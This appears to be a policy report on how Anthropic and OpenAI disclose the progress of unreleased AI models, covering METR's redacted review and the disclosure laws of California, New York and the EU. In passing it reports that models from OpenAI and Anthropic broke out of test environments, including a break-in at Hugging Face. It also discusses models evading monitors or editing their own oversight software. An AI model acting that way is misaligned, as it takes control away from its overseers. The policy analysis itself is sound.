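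Some weaker evidence is public. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains, and a twelvefold gain in individual work is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain in the company's progress unless much of the process remains slow for other reasons.

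METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it. The public therefore gains less from knowing that an honest expert has seen the evidence than it would if the evidence clearly pointed one way.

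### Was Anthropic right to redact so much?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought the company had made the right decision and said it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

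The safety part of this argument is reasonable. If AI is already speeding up AI research, instructions for doing it well could shorten the time everyone has to prepare. But the argument is also partly commercial, which is a reason to read the safety part carefully, especially since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

Disclosing how fast Anthropic is moving is different from disclosing how it does so. A roadmap consists of methods, such as which experiments the AI runs and where extra computing power improves results. Knowing the growth rate gives rivals some encouragement, but Anthropic had already let METR publish it. Redacting the methods is therefore easy to defend, while redacting further measurements of speed needs a more specific reason. Some measurements also reveal methods, and METR noted that it could hardly describe some of the redactions without revealing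 what they concealed.

Anthropic could take two easy steps to reduce what readers lose through the redactions. It could publish a hash of the full report now and promise to release the text on a fixed date, by which time the methods in it will be old. It could also let legislators read the full version. thezvi, who accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, suggests that Congress subpoena it.

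### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same access let METR check a claim Anthropic had already published. The August risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. By the time its research reaches that speed, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to have monitoring in place throughout its AI development.

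The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the indicators Anthropic relied on, and thought "roughly two" a more informative description than "less than two".

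Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But a difference of 0.03 means nothing when the plausible range is so wide, and readers had no way to know how close the company was to its threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It also judged that the August report had understated the acceleration.

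This case supports third-party review better than the larger assessment does, because a reviewer found a specific mismatch between what a company believed and what it told the public. It also weakens the usual defence of secrecy, since admitting that the figure might be above two would not have helped a competitor build anything.

### OpenAI publishes its loss data

On 22 November, less than three weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its own progress. It gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI measured this loss on its own code, which was not in the models' training data.

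A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its loss is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39. If it raises the probability to one half, the loss falls to about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 4 and 2 in these examples. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

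In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR used the published figures to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further increase in computing power reduces the loss by less, so progress should slow down. Because the figures were public, METR could do the calculation without being invited to, and anyone who doubted the factor of seven could download the same figures and try another starting date.

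By contrast, METR had seen Anthropic's historical data on the strength of its models in pretraining but could give the public only a summary of what the data covered. OpenAI's decision shows that one leading company considered a curve of this kind safe enough to give to its competitors. It doesn't prove that Anthropic could safely have done the same, since the two companies' data may reveal different things.

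OpenAI's data also have limits. Outsiders don't have the test code, so they must trust that the models had not seen it and that OpenAI measured them all in the same way. Better prediction of one company's code may not mean equal gains elsewhere. The data also show how fast the models improved but not why, a question METR spent eleven weeks on. A steep curve is also good publicity. In the same post, OpenAI suggested that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, a prospect that alarms some readers and appeals to investors.

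### How independent is an invited reviewer?

Donations fund METR, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no company could easily ruin it by withholding money. But METR can evaluate an unreleased model only if the company invites it, and a company that dislikes the result can decline to invite it again. METR's *Featured Research* page lists several evaluations that it ran without any involvement from the developer, all of them on already available models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen.

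METR's record suggests that this dependence has not made it timid about its main conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It criticised the staff survey's sample size and framing, and thought the argument overlooked that research could accelerate greatly before full automation. Anthropic still gave METR access for eleven weeks that autumn.

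The terms have varied between exercises. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked under the strictest terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication altogether.

| Published in 2026 | What METR could examine | What companies could do | What they removed |
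|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Redact their own information or leave silently, but not approve the report | Some supporting details |
| Review of misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication | Nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

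The company with a veto removed nothing, and the largest redactions came where METR had seen the most. A lightweight review contains few secrets, so a company loses little by publishing it in full. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness. A better measure is whether the reviewer saw enough to find a serious problem and was free to say publicly that it had found one.

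Giving a reviewer deep access also creates another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models and, in a separate incident, probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies have some reason to be careful about which reviewers they admit, but if they use this as a reason to admit only one or two, the public has few second opinions.

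A reviewer also depends on the company's staff, who know which records exist and what the numbers mean. At Anthropic, METR worked most closely with two of the company's specialists in measuring acceleration. Staff will be less helpful if they fear they could be fired for answering candidly.

This concern came up on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

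The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides' accounts could be true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens everyone else. Outsiders don't know what information the researchers shared or what the policies allowed, so they can't tell who was right. OpenAI did not shut METR out. On 22 October, less than two weeks after the announcement, METR published a critical report on OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, based on three weeks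 of testing with deep access.

Korbak's account nevertheless points to a gap that companies and evaluators could close before the next review. Their agreements, which set out what an evaluator may publish, could also state what employees may tell the evaluator, whom to ask when they are unsure, and that the company will not punish an honest mistake made within those limits.

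## What do current laws require developers to disclose?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR inside access voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure. These laws mostly cover the risk of disasters, not how well a model works, and developers give most of the required information about unreleased models to officials in confidence.

### Three sets of rules

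California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary code or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

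The table compares the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the AI Act together with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties for those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
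| **What they must report** | A safety framework; for each deployed model, its uses, restrictions and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The same, with a more detailed framework | A safety framework; a report on each model, its risks and its safeguards; technical documentation |
| **Who receives it** | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal-use risk | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents and internal-use risk | The EU's AI Office; companies that build on the model; the public "as necessary" |
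| **When it is due** | Model report by deployment; internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Framework within five business days of its adoption; model report before the model goes on the market |
| **What they may redact** | Trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with an explanation | The same | Nothing in the framework sent to the AI Office; the public gets summaries |
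| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European threshold for training compute is ten times lower than the American one. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face its duties. They warned that a threshold suited to a handful of models when the Act passed might soon stop working as intended.

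Because the statute sets a threshold for training operations, a developer can no longer decide for itself which models count as "frontier", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. California's total also includes operations used in any later fine-tuning. But developers don't have to publish the number of operations, so outsiders may still be unable to tell which models the law covers.

### What the public learns from the state laws

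Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Much of the required content is basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report.

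These larger developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, how the developer uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law leaves the substance to the developer and doesn't set a threshold or name a test that every developer must run.

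Neither state requires a general account of what a model can't do. A developer could comply without publishing an error rate, a false-alarm rate or the elicitation method behind a score. The AI Act comes closer because it requires developers to give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, developers provide this documentation to those companies and, on request, to the AI Office.

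California and New York define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

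The second kind may not cover attacks that people direct, however much damage they do. If criminals direct a model while it helps them break into hospitals, for example, the attack has human oversight and may fall outside the definition. Such attacks were a large part of Anthropic's worry about Mythos Preview, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require developers to report on them.

A developer that redacts a passage must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the full text for five years, which would let an investigator compare the two versions later. But the laws require only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer that leaves an awkward detail out of the summary from the start has no redaction to justify.

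A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits what a developer can leave out of a summary, because omitting a finding could make the summary misleading. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect borderline claims such as Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

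### When a developer "deploys" a model

The public reporting requirement depends on how the laws define "deploy". Under both state laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count.

Three groups had access to Mythos Preview, and only one group's access appears to count as deployment. Use by Anthropic's own staff did not count, because staff are not a third party. METR and the UK AI Security Institute are third parties, but their access did not count either, because they were evaluating the model. Project Glasswing's partners used it to search their own software for flaws, which looks like ordinary use. If so, Anthropic had to publish a report by the time the partners got access, even though the public couldn't use the model.

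It is harder to say whether Anthropic had deployed the model to the small group of customers already testing it in late March. It had if they were mainly using the model for their own work, but not if Anthropic gave them access mainly to learn how well it worked. Usually only the developer knows enough to decide, and it has a reason to call an early release an evaluation.

Neither law requires a public transparency report on a model that the developer keeps inside the company, so none was required for Model 2 while only Anthropic's staff used it, or for GPT-6.1 Astra once OpenAI had shelved it. Developers must still explain in their public frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Readers therefore learn the procedure, but not which models it applies to or what the company found.

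### How reports on internal use became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose more to the public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. One change removed risk assessments for models used internally from the public disclosure requirements. Large developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

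The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised totals on safety incidents. The report does not cover assessments of internal use, so Californians may learn nothing from the summaries, even in aggregate.

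The legislature explained in the act that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to protect a description of how a model evaded its monitors, but a weaker reason to hide that a company has a much stronger model, roughly when staff began using it, or whether the company considers the risk low. Anthropic published all three facts about Mythos Preview once it announced the model.

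Confidential reports still have some value because officials who receive one every quarter can notice a sudden change and ask questions before a launch. But SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk without specifying how thorough the assessment must be. The act also doesn't give the office a general power to demand the evidence behind it.

### What New York changed

New York's legislators replaced the RAISE Act's original text with one that copies most of California's definitions. Most of the remaining differences make the New York law stricter. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, while California requires the developer to describe its approach. A company that wants to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the state to agree to the new schedule.

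New York's summaries are also confidential, but officials may share them with other government bodies. From 2028, the responsible office must publish an annual report that includes any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use the report to tell the public how far ahead internal models are, without naming companies. It may also write rules that add reporting or publication requirements. An earlier version of California's SB 53 gave the attorney general a narrower power, to adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed it.

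National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the office, known as DIGIT, has opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and that current guidance requires each internal-use summary within 30 days of the end of a quarter. A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by the end of April. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. California's law does not provide for a comparable review.

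### What the EU's AI Office sees

The Code deals with unreleased models more directly than the state laws do. A company that signs it must write a framework that takes account of the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". The company also commits to run light tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training compute, and a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

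The company must also forecast in its framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models. It gives a separate estimate, with reasons, for each risk that it divides into tiers. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anything similar. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions, so European officials should know about the models a company expects to build as well as those it already has.

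Signatories give details of a particular model in a second document, the Model Report. According to the law firm BCLP, they must send it to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the report to cover how the company has used the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. If staff used a model to write code and generate training data for its successor, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview, the AI Office should learn of it from the report.

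But it finds out when the model is about to go on the market. A company that never plans to sell a model never faces that deadline, although its framework should still cover how it manages the risk. The European public may learn less than Californians do about models on sale because, according to LexBlog, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "as necessary".

### Which accidents developers must report

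California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer must report the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone is killed or injured. It must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which implies more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis confirms that legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm.

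OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in to California only if the models had deceived OpenAI, and lawyers could argue about whether evading a sealed test environment counts as deception. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway, but a less forthcoming company might have decided it didn't need to tell anyone.

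New York uses the same list with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. OpenAI took days to realise that its own model was behind the Hugging Face break-in, so even this deadline would have started late.

### Compliance and enforcement so far

Compliance with California's SB 53 looks fairly good from what is publicly visible. Anthropic and OpenAI generally published system cards at launch in 2026, after a year in which some of the industry's cards were late or missing. The law may have contributed, but Anthropic was already publishing long cards at launch before it applied.

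Compliance with the other disclosure rules is hard to judge from outside. The California emergency office's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offers a portal for confidential reports on incidents and internal use. The public can't see who has used it, and only the state's attorney general can sue over a missing report. New York's attorney general will have the same role and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

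European enforcement is further along. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Its first major use of these powers followed the break-ins that summer by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October, on the advice of a panel of scientific experts, the AI Office asked both companies about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the office sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

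On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies, so neither company is yet formally accused of breaking the law.

The case may decide how far the AI Act applies before a model is launched. The Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Another possible argument, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

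If the official's reading is right, a company can keep a dangerous model in-house and the rules won't apply until something goes wrong outside the company. But if the Commission established a duty to assess risk during internal research, the AI Office would have a reason to ask for evidence earlier.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Securities law can also require companies to disclose facts that AI laws don't. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement must describe important risks to the business, and the company amends it as circumstances change. Investors can sue if it contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact that the company had to include. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

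In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had left this out of the previous day's system card.

Securities law doesn't specifically require companies to report safety thresholds, and Anthropic may have included the statement out of caution. But investors had reasons to care about it. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time its research reached that speed, and those measures cost money and could delay products. Faster research could also make the company much more valuable or expose it to new regulation.

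Under the duty to investors, an unreleased model matters if it could change the company's prospects, regardless of how much computing power it used. The possible damages rise with investors' losses, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly exclude a fall in share value from what counts as property damage. Once its shares are listed, a company must file quarterly and annual reports whether or not it launches a model.

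But the law protects investors, and a fault that matters greatly to a hospital or a school may be too small to affect the value of a huge company. A company can also tell investors that it has reached a threshold without publishing the test results that would let them check.

### Are the laws too weak?

One criticism is that these laws let developers decide how safe their models must be. The California committee acknowledged that SB 53 takes a "very light-touch approach" and prescribes no particular standards. A company with a vague framework can comply more easily than one that makes precise promises. A company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could lower a standard, launch a model and explain the change afterwards.

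The penalties add to this concern. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The same company could be fined up to $600 million under the AI Act. California's penalty applies to each violation, so several failures would cost more, but a rich company could still treat the total as a minor expense.

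Supporters can reply that SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable. Before the law, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked mainly its reputation. A large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published framework. The act also protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR.

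That reply is convincing for precise promises but not for vague ones, and it doesn't address the lack of independent checking. Legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, but Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual audits by outside organisations from 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that state officials will receive the full audit and the public a redacted summary. The audits will examine whether a company follows its framework, which is useful, but a company with a weak framework could still pass. Neither California nor New York lets officials block a model because it is dangerous, though some bills in Congress would create that power.

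### Or too much of a burden?

The industry objects to the laws' cost, inconsistency and vague duties. Mondaq describes the RAISE Act as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. A company that suffers an incident may have 15 days to report it in California but 72 hours in New York. In New York it also has to register, name its main owners and pay a share of the office's running costs.

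TechNet, a group that represents technology executives, objected to the Illinois audits in particular. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, quotes its representative's concern that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. His reply shows that auditors exist, but not that two of them would reach the same verdict. TechNet's objection is strongest where a company's framework is vague, because the auditor then has to decide what the company meant. Companies can reduce that problem by writing clearer commitments.

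The general complaint about cost is less persuasive. Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the public model report can be part of a system card they already publish. The state laws require much less than the 240 pages Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview. Companies can amend an incident report as they learn more, and California and New York can accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict.

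Some of the companies covered by these laws support them. Anthropic backed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, which the state's House passed 110 to 0. Their support doesn't prove that the requirements are easy to meet, since a large developer may welcome rules that are harder for smaller rivals to follow. However, the revenue threshold exempts smaller rivals from most of the requirements. Sponsors also hoped that similar laws in several states would create a national standard. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40% of the American AI market. A developer can write one framework that satisfies the strictest of the three laws and use it everywhere, though it will still have to track each state's deadlines.

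## How could a disclosure duty reach models that are never released?

In California and New York, a developer must publish a report on a model only once it gives outsiders access to the model. Lawmakers could choose another trigger, such as the start of internal use, a fixed calendar or a jump in ability. The choice affects when people learn about a model, how much the report costs, and whether the developer gains by keeping the model in-house.

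### What goes wrong with a release trigger

Requiring disclosure at release is convenient because developers already test a model and write a system card before launch. A legislator only has to add items to the card, and anyone can see whether the card was published on time.

But the duty also makes releasing a model more expensive than keeping it. This will rarely matter for a model that earns billions, though it could for one like Anthropic's Model 2, which was only slightly better than the company's public model. Bad test results strengthen the incentive to withhold a model, because the developer no longer has to report on it after deciding that it is too unreliable to release. OpenAI made that decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

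Requiring reports before launch may also make them worse. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so staff will finish a required report quickly, even if badly. Safety researchers then spend their time on paperwork when they are busiest. Giving companies a month after launch to report would ease the rush, but the rule would still leave out models that never launch.

Requiring disclosure only at release also implies that the danger starts then, although a model can do harm while only staff are using it. Even people who know this may organise their safety work around the launch, because that is when the report is due.

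### Three other triggers

If the duty began when a developer first used a model internally, the public would hear about the model as early as is reasonable, and the developer could not avoid reporting by cancelling the launch. But the rush would come earlier, and researchers would have to wait for a report before using their new model. Companies would also resist announcing products that might be months from sale.

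It is also hard to say when internal use begins. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that internal systems can change continuously through further training and redeployment. If ten engineers try a half-trained version for an afternoon, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the company has begun to use it. A developer could therefore delay its report by describing months of real work as a trial.

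A fixed reporting schedule avoids this argument. If a report is due every quarter, staff can plan for it, no launch has to wait for it, and outsiders notice when it is late. Cancelling a release doesn't change the date. But the rule should cover every model used during the quarter, or a company could switch one off the day before the report to avoid disclosing it.

The main weakness of reporting on a fixed schedule is that staff may use a model for weeks before the company reports on it. Until then, the company is treating results from an earlier model as evidence that the later one is safe. That is reasonable if models improve gradually and the safeguards have a margin, for example if they are strong enough for any model the company is likely to train in the next six months. This is a demanding standard, because at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete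 grows about 3.2-fold in six months. If progress becomes faster, reports will have to be more frequent.

A trigger based on a jump in ability would produce a report when there is something important to say and require little work the rest of the time. It is also the easiest trigger to evade, because the developer runs the tests. It can get a low score by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities, or avoid a score by postponing the test. Words such as "much more capable" are also open to dispute. The rule should compare each new model with the last one the developer reported, not with the previous model. Otherwise, if the threshold were five points, a developer could train three models in a row, each two points better than the last, and never report the six-point gain.

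A disclosure duty could also combine scheduled reports with a capability test. A company would have to include an internal model in its next quarterly report if the model was clearly more capable than the company's public models and staff had used it for longer than a set period. Lawmakers could protect launch plans by letting companies delay publication for a few months, but at the current pace of development, the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

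### Counting the days for Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, the amount of warning would have depended heavily on what triggered the duty to disclose. The table gives the days of warning before the model's limited release on 7 April 2026 and before the launch of Fable 5, the comparable public model, on 9 June, assuming that a public report is due on the day of the trigger. The table lists limited release separately because the state laws appear to count it as deployment.

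| Trigger | Report due | Warning before the limited release | Warning before the public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 9 June | None | None |
| Limited release | 7 April | None | 63 days |
| Start of internal use | 24 February | 42 days | 105 days |
| End of each quarter | 31 March | 7 days | 70 days |
| Jump in ability | Between 24 February and 7 April | 0 to 42 days | 63 to 105 days |

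The first row applies the public-release trigger loosely. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview itself to the public, so a strict trigger would have produced a report on Fable 5 and none on Mythos Preview. The last row gives a range because the date depends on when Anthropic would have had to decide that the model was a jump. Anthropic suspected this when it opened the model to staff, but it could have waited for the full test results it published in April.

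The quarterly figure depends on luck, because staff happened to start using the model 35 days before the end of a quarter. Had they started on 1 April, the report would have come 90 days after they started, leaving 15 days of warning in the 105-day delay before launch. If models are equally likely to enter use on any day of the quarter, the average wait for a report is about 45 days and the average warning about 60. Giving companies another 30 days to write the report, as New York does for its confidential summaries, would halve the average warning to 30 days. In the worst case, the report would come out 15 days after the launch.

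A report on 24 February would have been the earliest but also the least informative, because Anthropic had reviewed the model's behaviour for only a day and had not yet found the problems that emerged once staff were using it. Defenders would have gained more from a short notice in February that the model existed and seemed unusually good at hacking, followed by the full card in April, than from either document alone.

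### Counting the days for Model 2

Disclosure rules for unreleased models are best measured by how long outsiders wait to hear about a model, since there is no launch date to count back from. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 by 15 July 2026. A rule triggered by release would never have required a report. A rule triggered by internal use would have required one by 15 July, and a quarterly rule by 30 September, up to 77 days later. Anthropic published a voluntary report on 14 August, sooner than the quarterly rule might have required.

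A disclosure duty triggered by a jump in capability might have missed Model 2, which was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index but well ahead on its research test. The outcome would have depended on the test used, so a law would have to name the test or let somebody other than the developer choose it.

No single reporting trigger works well for both Mythos Preview and Model 2. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting every 90 days or whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. A significant change in use would probably have triggered a report on Mythos Preview before the 90 days were up. The 90-day limit would have guaranteed a report on Model 2 even if Anthropic had thought the change too small to mention.

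### What the report should contain

A timely report can still be useless. Charnock and colleagues list questions in four categories about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data. The questions also cover publicly available models, because these can do just as much damage if they have access to the company's training systems. The researchers concede that answering the questions has risks.

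| Category | Sample questions | Risks of answering |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How does the model differ from public ones in fields such as hacking? What share of the computing power for running models internally goes to it? | Rivals learn about a new training run early, or speed up their own internal research |
| **Usage** | What tasks does it do? Does it work without human steering for minutes, hours or days? | Rivals copy the workflow; regulators or the public object to how little people supervise it |
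| **Safety mitigations** | What monitors the model? Has the company tried to get the model to fool the monitors? | Attackers learn where the safeguards are weak |
| **Governance** | Which uses are forbidden? Who has access? | Companies avoid examining themselves closely, or excuse weak practices by pointing to a worse competitor |

As a remedy, they suggest giving the public a general account and regulators or trusted evaluators a detailed one. They note that companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to debug the training of new Codex versions.

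Companies that find the whole list too long could start by reporting four things: which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last item is the most original. As a hypothetical example, if a company reported that experts had reviewed 90% of changes in January and 30% in June, readers would learn a lot about how quickly AI was taking over its research, and the company would reveal almost nothing about its methods to competitors.

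Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use but left this out as less important, which is harder to understand than their other omissions. The date when staff began using a model is easy to report and understand, and without it outsiders can't measure how long the company has been ahead of them. The comparison of triggers above was possible only because Anthropic published that date for Mythos Preview.

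The paper doesn't estimate what the reports would cost, but it predicts that most of the expense would come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process. After that, large developers could give the public redacted versions of the confidential summaries they already write for California, and most of the extra cost would come from deciding what to redact.

The paper acknowledges that nobody outside the company could easily check the answers, but argues that companies have weak incentives to mislead because their reports leave a record that regulators can later use against them. That seems optimistic, since outsiders learned how close Anthropic might be to its research threshold in August only because METR had read the private version of its risk report.

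### When a new report is needed

Requiring a report every 90 days or at each significant change leaves open what counts as significant. Delaney and colleagues (2026), whose scheme Charnock and colleagues summarise, would require a company to update its report when something invalidates its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. For example, if that argument depends on the model being unable to edit its own monitoring software, a company that gave the model permission to do so would have to submit a new report, even though the model itself had not changed.

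A safety case of this kind can cover two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses it. For each, the company considers means, motive and opportunity. A jump in hacking ability increases the means, signs of misalignment suggest a motive, and access to the training systems provides the opportunity.

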